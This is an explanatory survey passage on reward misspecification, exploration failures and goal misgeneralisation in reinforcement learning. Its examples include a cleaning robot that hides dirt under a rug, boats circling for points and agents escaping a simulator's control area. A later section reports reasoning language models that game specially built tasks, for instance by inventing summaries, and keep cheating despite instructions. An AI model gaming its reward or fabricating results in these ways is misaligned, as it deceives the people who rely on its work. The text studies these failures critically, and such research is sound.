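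The pit is therefore the better choice if R is above 7.774. Jueng found the same threshold numerically. Like the thresholds in Snake, it depends on the discount factor. Without discounting it would be 9.6, and at γ = 0.85 it would be 4.90.

Jueng then trained agents with the pit at +5 and at +20, doing ten independent runs for each value, each with a different random seed. Each run lasted 600 episodes, and the agent chose 30% of its moves at random.

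| Reward for the pit | Return of the pit route | Return of the goal route | Optimal policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | goal | pit in 10 of 10 seeds |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | pit | pit in 10 of 10 seeds |

The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases. At +20 the agent does exactly what its reward favours, so the reward is misspecified. At +5 the reward still favours the goal, but the agent gives up more than a third of the return it could have had. This is an exploration failure, because the pit is close to the start and ends the episode, so the agent learns to go there before it has found anything better. Jueng reports that 100% of the training episodes ended in a pit. Once the agent's estimates favour the pit, it would need several lucky random moves to get past it, and any particular random move has only a 7.5% chance.

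With the pit at +5, more exploration would probably lead the agent to learn the route to the goal. Agents that moved entirely at random during training still learned that route with the original rewards. Random moves don't depend on the rewards, so such an agent would reach the goal just as often with the pit at +5. With the pit at +20, more exploration would only strengthen the agent's preference for the pit.

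Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking. The mistake is easy to make because the designer has just put a suspicious number into the code and the agent goes straight for it. Jueng corrected it with value iteration, which gave the optimal policy under the edited reward. Comparing the agent's behavior with the optimal policy also works as a general test. The training is at fault if the optimal policy does what the designer wants and the agent doesn't, but if the optimal policy itself does something the designer doesn't want, the reward is at fault. In that case, a better-trained agent will behave worse.

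In a larger environment, where nobody can compute the optimal policy, the test can't confirm that the agent's policy is optimal, but finding one policy that earns more still shows that it isn't. At +5, the eight-step walk to the goal earns more than the agent's policy, and a student can find that walk by hand.

A bug in the learning code is an unlikely alternative explanation. With the original rewards and 50,000 episodes of training, the learned policy chose an optimal action in 98.5% of the states on average.

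### A robot that hides the dirt

A pit worth +20 is an error that a designer would spot on rereading the code. Hilda Adwubi Osei deliberately included a more realistic error in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. Her robot has to carry dirt from four cells to a bin, one unit at a time. Besides moving and vacuuming, it can cover dirt with a rug. Its reward comes from a simulated sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, including those covered by a rug. The true reward, which the agent never receives, counts deliveries to the bin.

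Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that covered all the dirt ended with a sensor count of 24.0 and no deliveries. An honest policy ended with 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. The final counts are nearly equal, but the agent's discount factor of 0.95 favours covering the dirt, because a trip to the bin delays the next gain and brings no reward itself, so the reward is misspecified by the test above.

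A DQN trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's count learned to hide dirt. In the final run it covered two units, delivered none and reached a count of 23. The paper calls this near-maximal, but a robot that stands still gets 20, since 20 of the 25 cells start clean. The agent gained 3 of the 4 further points available under the flawed reward.

Osei also defines a cost, which is 1 for every unit the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over an episode, the gain in the sensor's count then equals the number of deliveries plus the cost. The proof goes through what can happen to a unit of dirt:

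| The robot … | Gain in sensor count | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the gain is the sum of the other two numbers, so this is also true of the totals. The robot can carry only one unit, so at most one can be left in its hands at the end, and the cost counts it. (Osei's proof lists only the first three rows and claims that they cover every case. They don't, but the missing row adds nothing to either side.)

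The proposed fix subtracts twice the cost from the training reward, so covering a unit now earns 1 − 2 = −1, while delivering it still earns +1. The agent trained this way covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. The paper describes the agent's policy as free of both hiding and abandoning dirt, but this contradicts the reported cost of 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have been holding a unit of dirt at the end. The figures for the first agent are also inconsistent. A rise from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3, but the check of the identity uses a gain of 2 and a cost of 2.

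The identity also makes the fix less impressive. If the gain equals deliveries plus cost, the gain minus the cost is the number of deliveries. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward, but anyone who can compute the cost can compute the true reward by subtraction. The fix works only if the designer already knows every way of cheating and can detect each one. The paper also derives a guarantee that if a hard limit keeps the cost at or below K, the number of deliveries is at least the gain minus K. The guarantee is correct, but a robot that never moves also satisfies it, with zero on both sides.

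The penalty wasn't enough by itself. Random exploration quickly finds the cover action but rarely the whole sequence of fetching and delivering, so Osei recorded 20 episodes of honest cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent slid back towards its old behaviour despite the penalty. The repaired agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and the paper includes no agent trained with the demonstrations but without the penalty. Both agents trained on a single fixed layout, so it is also unclear whether the repaired agent would deliver anything on another one. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary agent can discover hiding without help, but weak evidence that the fix works.

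### The boat race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also pairs the reward the agent receives with a hidden measure of what the designer wants. Its boat race, modelled on a loophole in a video game, became the standard toy example. A track of eight cells surrounds a wall, with an arrow on the middle cell of each side. The agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow cell clockwise and loses 1 on every step. The designer wants the boat to go round as fast as possible, and the hidden measure is its net clockwise progress.

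A boat that does laps enters an arrow cell and a corner cell in turn, so it earns +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. A boat that moves back and forth between a corner and the next arrow cell earns the same sequence. Each collects 50 in an episode of 100 steps, though the first completes 12½ laps and the second none. Because their rewards match at every step, their returns are equal under any discount factor.

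Value iteration would therefore return both racing and going back and forth as optimal. The two earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer racing, and which behaviour it learns depends on the learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 seeds each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to go back and forth, probably because this requires the right action in only two cells, whereas a lap requires it in eight. A potential-based reward would not have had this loophole.

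Leike and colleagues deliberately judged the agents by a measure the agents never receive, because designers in practice also leave things out of the reward. One can object that this is unfair, and they say that neither agent has any mechanism for dealing with the problem. The result is easy to reproduce. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed ten well-behaved boats as a starting point and had to train them on the hidden measure, because an agent trained on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself. Others now pose the problem to language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), for instance, prints the board and the rewards in a text prompt.

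### Whether more capable agents exploit a flaw more

At +20, a better Q-learner gets to the pit more reliably. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether capability has this effect more generally. They used four environments larger than the grids above: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic in which the agent sets the level of restrictions, insulin dosing for a simulated patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each paired with a true reward. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. The agents' neural networks varied in size, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

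In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The kind of flaw seems to matter:

| Flaw in the proxy | Cases | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| a different quantity for the same aim | 4 | 3 |
| right quantity, measured in only part of the area | 1 | 1 |

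The numbers are too small to establish a general rule, but they fit the intuition that giving part of a reward the wrong weight is often a milder error than rewarding the wrong quantity.

In the clearest case, the agent controls some of the cars on a motorway with a slip road. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge into the traffic, which slows the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. As an illustration, suppose 20 cars all drive at 18 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 19 drive at 20, the average rises to 19, although the driver of the stopped car never arrives. Stopping always earned a higher reward, but the small networks didn't find it, so a designer who had tested the reward only with a small network would have approved it.

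Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. They trained the Riverraid agent for longer, gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, and gave the epidemic agent more test results. The true reward fell each time, but in the traffic and epidemic experiments the proxy reward stayed roughly level. In those two experiments, the agents moved among behaviours that the proxy rates about equally, as in the boat race, rather than exploiting the proxy for more reward. An experiment shows that the proxy favours the worse behaviour only if the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

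Riverraid is also a counterexample. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving long and shooting little, while the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from shooting. Larger networks shot less but flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their scores went up. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It did no harm as the networks grew, but the true reward eventually fell with longer training, so capability evidently can't be measured on a single scale.

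Some of the five failures also depend on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive at the assumed prices of $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. A doctor might well prefer the "misaligned" agent. The traffic case doesn't have this weakness, since hardly anyone would want a car to stay on the slip road indefinitely.

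Pan and colleagues checked whether the proxies correlated with the true reward. Across 30 runs of a given agent, the correlation was usually positive, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy. Of the proxies they tested, only the traffic proxy based on average speed had a negative correlation. A designer who sees the two rewards rise together therefore can't rule out that the agent is exploiting the proxy.

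### A correct reward and the wrong aim

An agent may also pursue the wrong thing after successful training with the right reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them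 for something other than what the reward was for.

The test from the pit experiment separates this failure from the others. In the new levels, the optimal policy under the written reward is to fetch the coin, so the reward isn't misspecified. Exploration didn't fail either, because the agent had found the coin repeatedly in training. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores high on it, while their agent scores low. The training levels contained nothing to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", and going right was probably easier to learn.

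The researchers describe the behaviour as "go right", but other descriptions would fit as well. The agent might, for example, have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. But the agent has a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The agent's two networks had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is risky to speak of "the goal" the agent has learned.

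The raw success rate can be misleading too. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a policy that only picked at random among rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. The trained agent probably got most of its coins because they lay in its path.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected keys and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect surplus keys before opening the last chest. Someone who saw only this behaviour would think the designer had mistakenly rewarded keys, and would correct a reward that had nothing wrong with it.

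One remedy is to vary the training levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level also found coins placed anywhere else.

Later work suggests that a little variation is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the right aim and the substitute call for different behaviour. In one maze, a mouse should find cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze with keys and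 chests, and about 1% in the third kind of maze. Higher shares are needed because a rare mistake barely lowers the average return. If the cheese is worth 1 and lies elsewhere in 1% of the levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, which ordinary training may never correct.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that pick out the levels with the highest regret, meaning those in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods usually helped, and the best version worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two aims. However, that version requires the best possible return for every level, which the researchers could compute only because the mazes were small. When one of the methods instead estimated this return from the agent's past results, it did worse than standard training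 in the maze with keys and chests. The methods also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which are the ones a designer is least likely to have thought about.

### Cause and frequency

Planted flaws are good evidence about causes because the researcher can change one number and leave everything else alone. When the pit's reward was −10, Jueng's agents learned to reach the goal, and when it was +5, they didn't. The edit caused the change in both edited cases, even though the optimal policy stayed the same at +5, and watching a finished agent could not have established that cause.

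These experiments don't show how often designers make such errors, because the flaws were deliberate. Osei supplied the rug, and Leike and colleagues built the track so that going back and forth would pay. Pan and colleagues' figure of five out of nine covers only rewards they wrote to study failure, so it can't be applied to rewards that people write for actual use. The unintended mistakes were in interpreting the results, and Jueng and Osei made them even though both were working with only 25 cells and knew exactly where the flaw was. Jueng at first blamed the reward for a failure of exploration, and Osei's paper wrongly states that the repaired robot abandoned no dirt.

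## What case reports of reward hacking show

Case reports, in which people describe what went wrong in their own projects, are evidence that designers also make such errors by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprising episodes from machine learning research, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists themselves. The paper divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is flawed, and the designer has to change what earns it. In the other, the environment is too loosely constrained, and the designer has to fix a bug or write down a rule they had taken for granted.

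### Subgoals that pay more than once

In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

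A circling bicycle moves towards the goal half the time. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre gained. A lap with a radius of 30 metres then earns 60 for 188 metres of riding, or about 0.32 per metre. Riding straight earns 1 per metre, but only until the bicycle arrives. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, the circling bicycle has earned more by the end of its 17th lap, provided there is no discounting and no separate reward for arriving. With discounting, circling is better only if a reward at the moment of arrival still keeps more than about 68% of its weight. (Potential-based shaping would have removed the profit from circling altogether.)

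The loophole was real, but it may not fully explain the circles. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a second reason, that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) reports that an earlier reinforcement-learning bicycle, probably Randløv and Alstrøm's, needed 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line. An agent that can't ride straight will circle even if riding straight would earn more reward.

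The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, the video game on which Leike and colleagues based their boat race. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent rewarded with the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

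The 20% is weak evidence by itself, because people racing to win aren't trying to maximize points. But OpenAI states that the agent scored higher than any boat can by completing the course normally. If that is right, better training would not have turned the agent into a normal racer, so the fault lay in the reward. No one could have spotted the problem from the score, because it looked like a success.

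Dharna and colleagues point out that the score might have been harmless on another course. Without a lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, the agent would probably not have learned to circle for ever. As in Snake, whether the agent gains by circling depends on the environment as well as on the code.

One of their newly documented cases comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, so they rewarded them for damage to the enemy's hit points or shield points. But the units of one race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that instead of killing these units, the agents let them recover and then shot their shields down again.

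Suppose agents are rewarded only for damage, at one point per point of damage, and an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it straight away earns 150. Shooting down the shield, letting it recover and then killing the unit earns 200, and each further recovery adds 50. The agents therefore do better by delaying as long as they can still kill the enemy before the battle ends, unless discounting or the risk of losing their own units outweighs the gain.

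The dungeon game NetHack is a less clear case. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface, which agents achieve so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents camped on the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues blame the score for this, but the camping could come as much from weak play. Because the score also rewards going deeper, a stronger player might well earn more by descending, while an agent that would soon die further down scores more by staying.

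### Endings at the wrong price

The tutorial snake's behavior was also an accident. It killed itself on its first move because living brought a larger penalty than dying. In the Atari game Road Runner, dying can even raise the score. Several researchers have watched agents get themselves killed near the end of the first level so that they can replay it and collect more points. In a 2017 experiment, a neural network trained on human examples blocked the moves that led to such deaths. The agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen, where the network failed to stop it.

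A newer case shows how much can depend on the rule that ends an episode. In simulations of a walking humanoid, an episode usually ends when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see which gaits their algorithm would find. The algorithm searches for many different gaits and sorts them by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. A share of zero for both feet seemed impossible to them. But they told Dharna and colleagues that the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

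This was a deliberate experiment, and the gait was a welcome surprise to researchers looking for variety. For someone who wants a robot that walks, though, the reward for moving forward is only part of the specification. The robot also stays upright because falling ends the trial and any further reward, so a programmer who removes the termination rule as a technical detail changes the task.

### A measurement in place of the state

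A reward function can only use quantities that the program computes, and these may not match what the designer has in mind. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

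If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block and stacking it on the blue one both leave its bottom face one block above the table, so they earn the same reward. As with the gridworld boat that went back and forth, the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer what the designer wanted. Flipping is also the easier movement, and if it is quicker, discounting favours it. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to forget because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

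In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge. Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game, therefore rewarded it for seeing something new, hoping it would explore the game world. His program stored shrunken copies of earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen wasn't close to any of them. The agent soon left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found that the moving water, flowers and people there kept combining at random to produce new screens. He raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

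Because Whidden changed only the threshold, the fix is good evidence that the animations had kept the agent in town. He also concluded that watching the flowers had satisfied the objective better than travelling would have. This is less certain, because a step could earn at most one novelty reward wherever the agent was, and travelling through unknown places also produces new screens. The agent may have stayed with the first steady source of reward it found, as Jueng's agents did when the pit was worth +5.

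Researchers at OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent to imitate human players from videos, then rewarded it for obtaining items such as a crafting table. The game had a bug that made an item appear in the inventory without being crafted if a player clicked on it in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough. The player couldn't use the item, but the reward function still counted it. The agent learned to exploit this bug, and because it never had a real crafting table, it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, which requires one.

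A version of the agent trained only on the first few minutes of human games didn't fall into this trap. The researchers attribute this to its stronger initial habits of gathering wood and making simple tools. As with Pan and colleagues' small networks, a designer who tested only this version would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

### Gaps in the simulator

Sometimes the reward is reasonable and the agent earns it in a way that should have been impossible. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which hiders earned reward for staying out of the seekers' sight, produced a whole series of such cases:

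| Simulation | What the simulator allowed | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, first version | the playing field had no edge | hiders took a wall and ran away behind it for ever |
| Hide-and-seek, later version | agents could push themselves along without touching the ground | seekers rode on top of boxes to the hiders' shelter |
| Hide-and-seek, later version | a ramp passed through the outer wall at the right angle | hiders pushed the ramps out of the game |
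| Walking robot | a bug let the robot slide | it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground |
| Doom, imitated by a neural network | fireballs vanished if the player moved in certain ways | the player moved so that monsters never hit it |

The running hiders are one of the few cases where the behaviour was almost certainly optimal, because they always won. The researchers responded by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the playing field. In the Doom case, the agent trained inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game, and the vanishing fireballs were one of the network's errors. The real game doesn't have this error, so a policy that relies on it fails there.

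Jakob Foerster recalls that in the StarCraft project's first experiments, the rewards rose and the team thought training was going as planned. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. The team fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary.

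Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed this case as a flawed reward if the team had penalised the agents for leaving instead. They also put the hiders under loosely constrained environments partly because of how the researchers fixed the problem. Their distinction therefore depends partly on the repair, although the error is the same whichever repair the designer chooses. It is still useful in practice, because a designer who has just watched an agent exploit a loophole tends to add another penalty, when changing the environment may be simpler and leave fewer new numbers to get wrong.

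### How these cases came to be known

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, started the best-known list of such cases in April 2018 with 30 examples from other people's lists. Anyone could submit more through a public form, and she kept those that fitted the definition of specification gaming and weren't merely surprising. The list had about 60 entries by April 2020, when DeepMind published its overview. Its growth partly reflects how many people had heard of it, since *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, reports that a burst of public attention brought in new submissions.

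*AI Finds A Way* is more careful about sources. It labels quotations from the researchers, and its compilers contacted some of them to check or add details. However, the compilers looked for surprising behaviour, and some accounts are memories of experiments several years old. Krakovna worked on both collections, and the boat in the lagoon, the Doom player and a robot hand that fooled its human judges appear in both, so adding up the entries would count these cases twice.

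Even well-known cases are sometimes retold inaccurately. Krakovna and colleagues present the CoastRunners targets as a badly designed shaping reward added to the task. By OpenAI's own account, its researchers used the score that came with the game. On that account, they failed to check an existing reward, and a designer who learns only to distrust shaping rewards could make the same mistake.

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a kind of failure can't happen. It also shows that competent people missed the flaw even with the code in front of them. Neither collection can show how common such failures are, because people whose agents learned the intended behavior have no failure to report. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. They may be right, but the same 26 anecdotes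 could have come from 50 projects or 50,000.

Collections of failures can also miss reward hacking that nobody noticed. Foerster's team found the escaping agents because they looked at the battles. A team that had only followed the rising rewards would have reported a success, and the case would not have appeared on any list of failures. The true rate of reward hacking could be far lower than the collections suggest or, among projects where nobody watches the agent, higher than the researchers realise.

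Most reports also leave open whether the reward or the training was at fault. They show that the agent did something unwanted and was rewarded for it, but few establish whether anything else would have earned more. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, one algorithm chose the forces acting on two competing simulated robots, and its reward was the difference between their scores. It seemed to make the task easier for one robot and harder for the other, but the researchers never fully worked out how it told the two apart.

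The pattern seems to carry over to language models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. All the leading commercial models they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the one with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the tasks 32% to 170% more often. Part of this increase may come from ability rather than inclination, because some models without the additional training had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Explicit instructions not to cheat usually reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero. Unlike the case reports, this study also counts the times the models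 behaved well. However, the researchers built every setting to be exploitable, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use, and the commercial models date from 2025.

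## What studies of reward designers show

Case reports seldom record what the designer was thinking. Researchers have studied how often people get a reward wrong, and why, by watching designers at work and examining the rewards they published.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey of 24 people who had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Eighteen had watched the agent after training and 15 had plotted some measure of its performance, but only two had scored example trajectories. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving too early. But an agent can get stuck even when its reward favours the right behaviour, as Jueng's agents did when the pit was worth +5, and a designer who then changes the reward is fixing the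 wrong part.

### A task with four numbers

Booth and colleagues studied designers at work using a toy environment called Hungry Thirsty. The agent has 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each step it can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating stops hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

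The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so a designer chooses just four numbers: the rewards for an agent that is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither, in that order. Using the metric itself as the reward gives (0, 0, 1, 1). A designer can't add a distance bonus like those in Snake, because the reward can't depend on where the agent is. This leaves much less room for mistakes than most real projects do.

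The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Booth and colleagues call them experts, although anyone who had passed an in-depth course on reinforcement learning could qualify. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were undergraduates. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. They thought aloud while the experimenter took notes, and could win $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

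The food and water can lie in 12 arrangements, and the reward had to work in all of them. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to compute the optimal policy under each submitted reward. They counted a reward as valid in an arrangement if this policy scored as well on the metric as the policy that was optimal for the metric. The result didn't depend on how well the participant's own agent had trained, so the test detects misspecified rewards, not exploration failures.

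| | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid in the easier layouts | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Valid in the hardest layouts | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

In the hardest layouts, food and water are in opposite corners and as far apart as the walls can make them. More than half of the participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy fails in these layouts. The program picked a layout at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and only 4 of the 12 layouts have food and water in opposite corners. Participants who trained only one agent on their final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of not seeing such a layout.

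All but one of the participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone. They tried about four different rewards each. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto, who advise against shaping, add an exploration bonus to the reward in one of their algorithms.

### Why drinking for ever pays

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Participant P25 gave the maximum of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which P25 considered the best state, and −1 to being both, which P25 considered the worst. P25 thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever.

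The calculation below shows why. The food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid. Suppose an agent never gets thirsty if it drinks on every step, and doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. It can then eat for ten steps on average, and thirst returns on the last of them.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, only hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.70 |
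| Eating until thirst returns | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9.00 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.30 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65, or 0.09 per step |
| Staying at the water instead | 29 | 29 × 0.3 = 8.70, or 0.30 per step |

The walk back costs more than the whole meal earns. And this is a lucky trip, because the chance of staying free of thirst for nine steps is only 0.9⁹, or 39%. Otherwise the agent has to turn back without having eaten. With those failed trips included, going for food earns about −0.08 per step. (If thirst can return even while the agent is drinking, staying at the water earns 0.17 per step, which is still more.)

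P25's ranking makes some sense, because an agent that isn't thirsty has better prospects than a thirsty one. It can eat as soon as it reaches the food. But a learning algorithm estimates these prospects itself, in its Q-values. P25 rewarded these prospects directly on every step, which is the error that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analysed in their three-state environment.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards adding up over time. One of them, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted the reward (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which gives 0.5 for that state, so an agent that drinks for ever earns 0.5 per step. Going for food earns about 0.62 per step if it is three steps away, but only about 0.39 if it is nine steps away. Booth and colleagues likewise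 found P23's reward valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. To apply the principle correctly, P23 would have had to calculate the reward for the longest distance.

Participants chose some reward values without a reason. P28 reasoned about three of the four states and gave the remaining one "some arbitrary small value". About half of the participants named a specific mistake at least once before they changed their reward.

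### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can favour the right behaviour and still work badly with a different algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it performs better than some other reward in the setting where the designer tested it, but worse than that same reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. The term comes from supervised learning, where an overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

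To measure how much the setting matters, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers, ten agents for each version. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent free of hunger over the whole of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The comparison between algorithms takes longer to run, so for that they used 107 rewards that the participants had written and that were valid in the easier layouts. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

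| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

With a tau of 0.11, two rewards keep their order in only about 55% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. One extreme case is the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1). Agents trained on it with γ = 0.8 were free of hunger for about 47 of the 200 steps in a game, but with γ = 0.99 for only about 6. This is probably because the values take longer to learn when γ is higher. An agent that never eats gets −1 on every step, which gives a discounted total of −5 at γ = 0.8 but −100 at γ = 0.99. If its estimates start at zero, untried actions look better than tried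 ones until the estimates have fallen most of the way to these totals, which takes far longer for −100 than for −5.

The comparison of learning rates is the easiest of these results to interpret, because changing the learning rate doesn't change the task that a reward specifies. A reward may drop in the ranking at a different discount factor because it now specifies a different task. Noise probably lowers all the figures somewhat, because an average over ten agents is imprecise.

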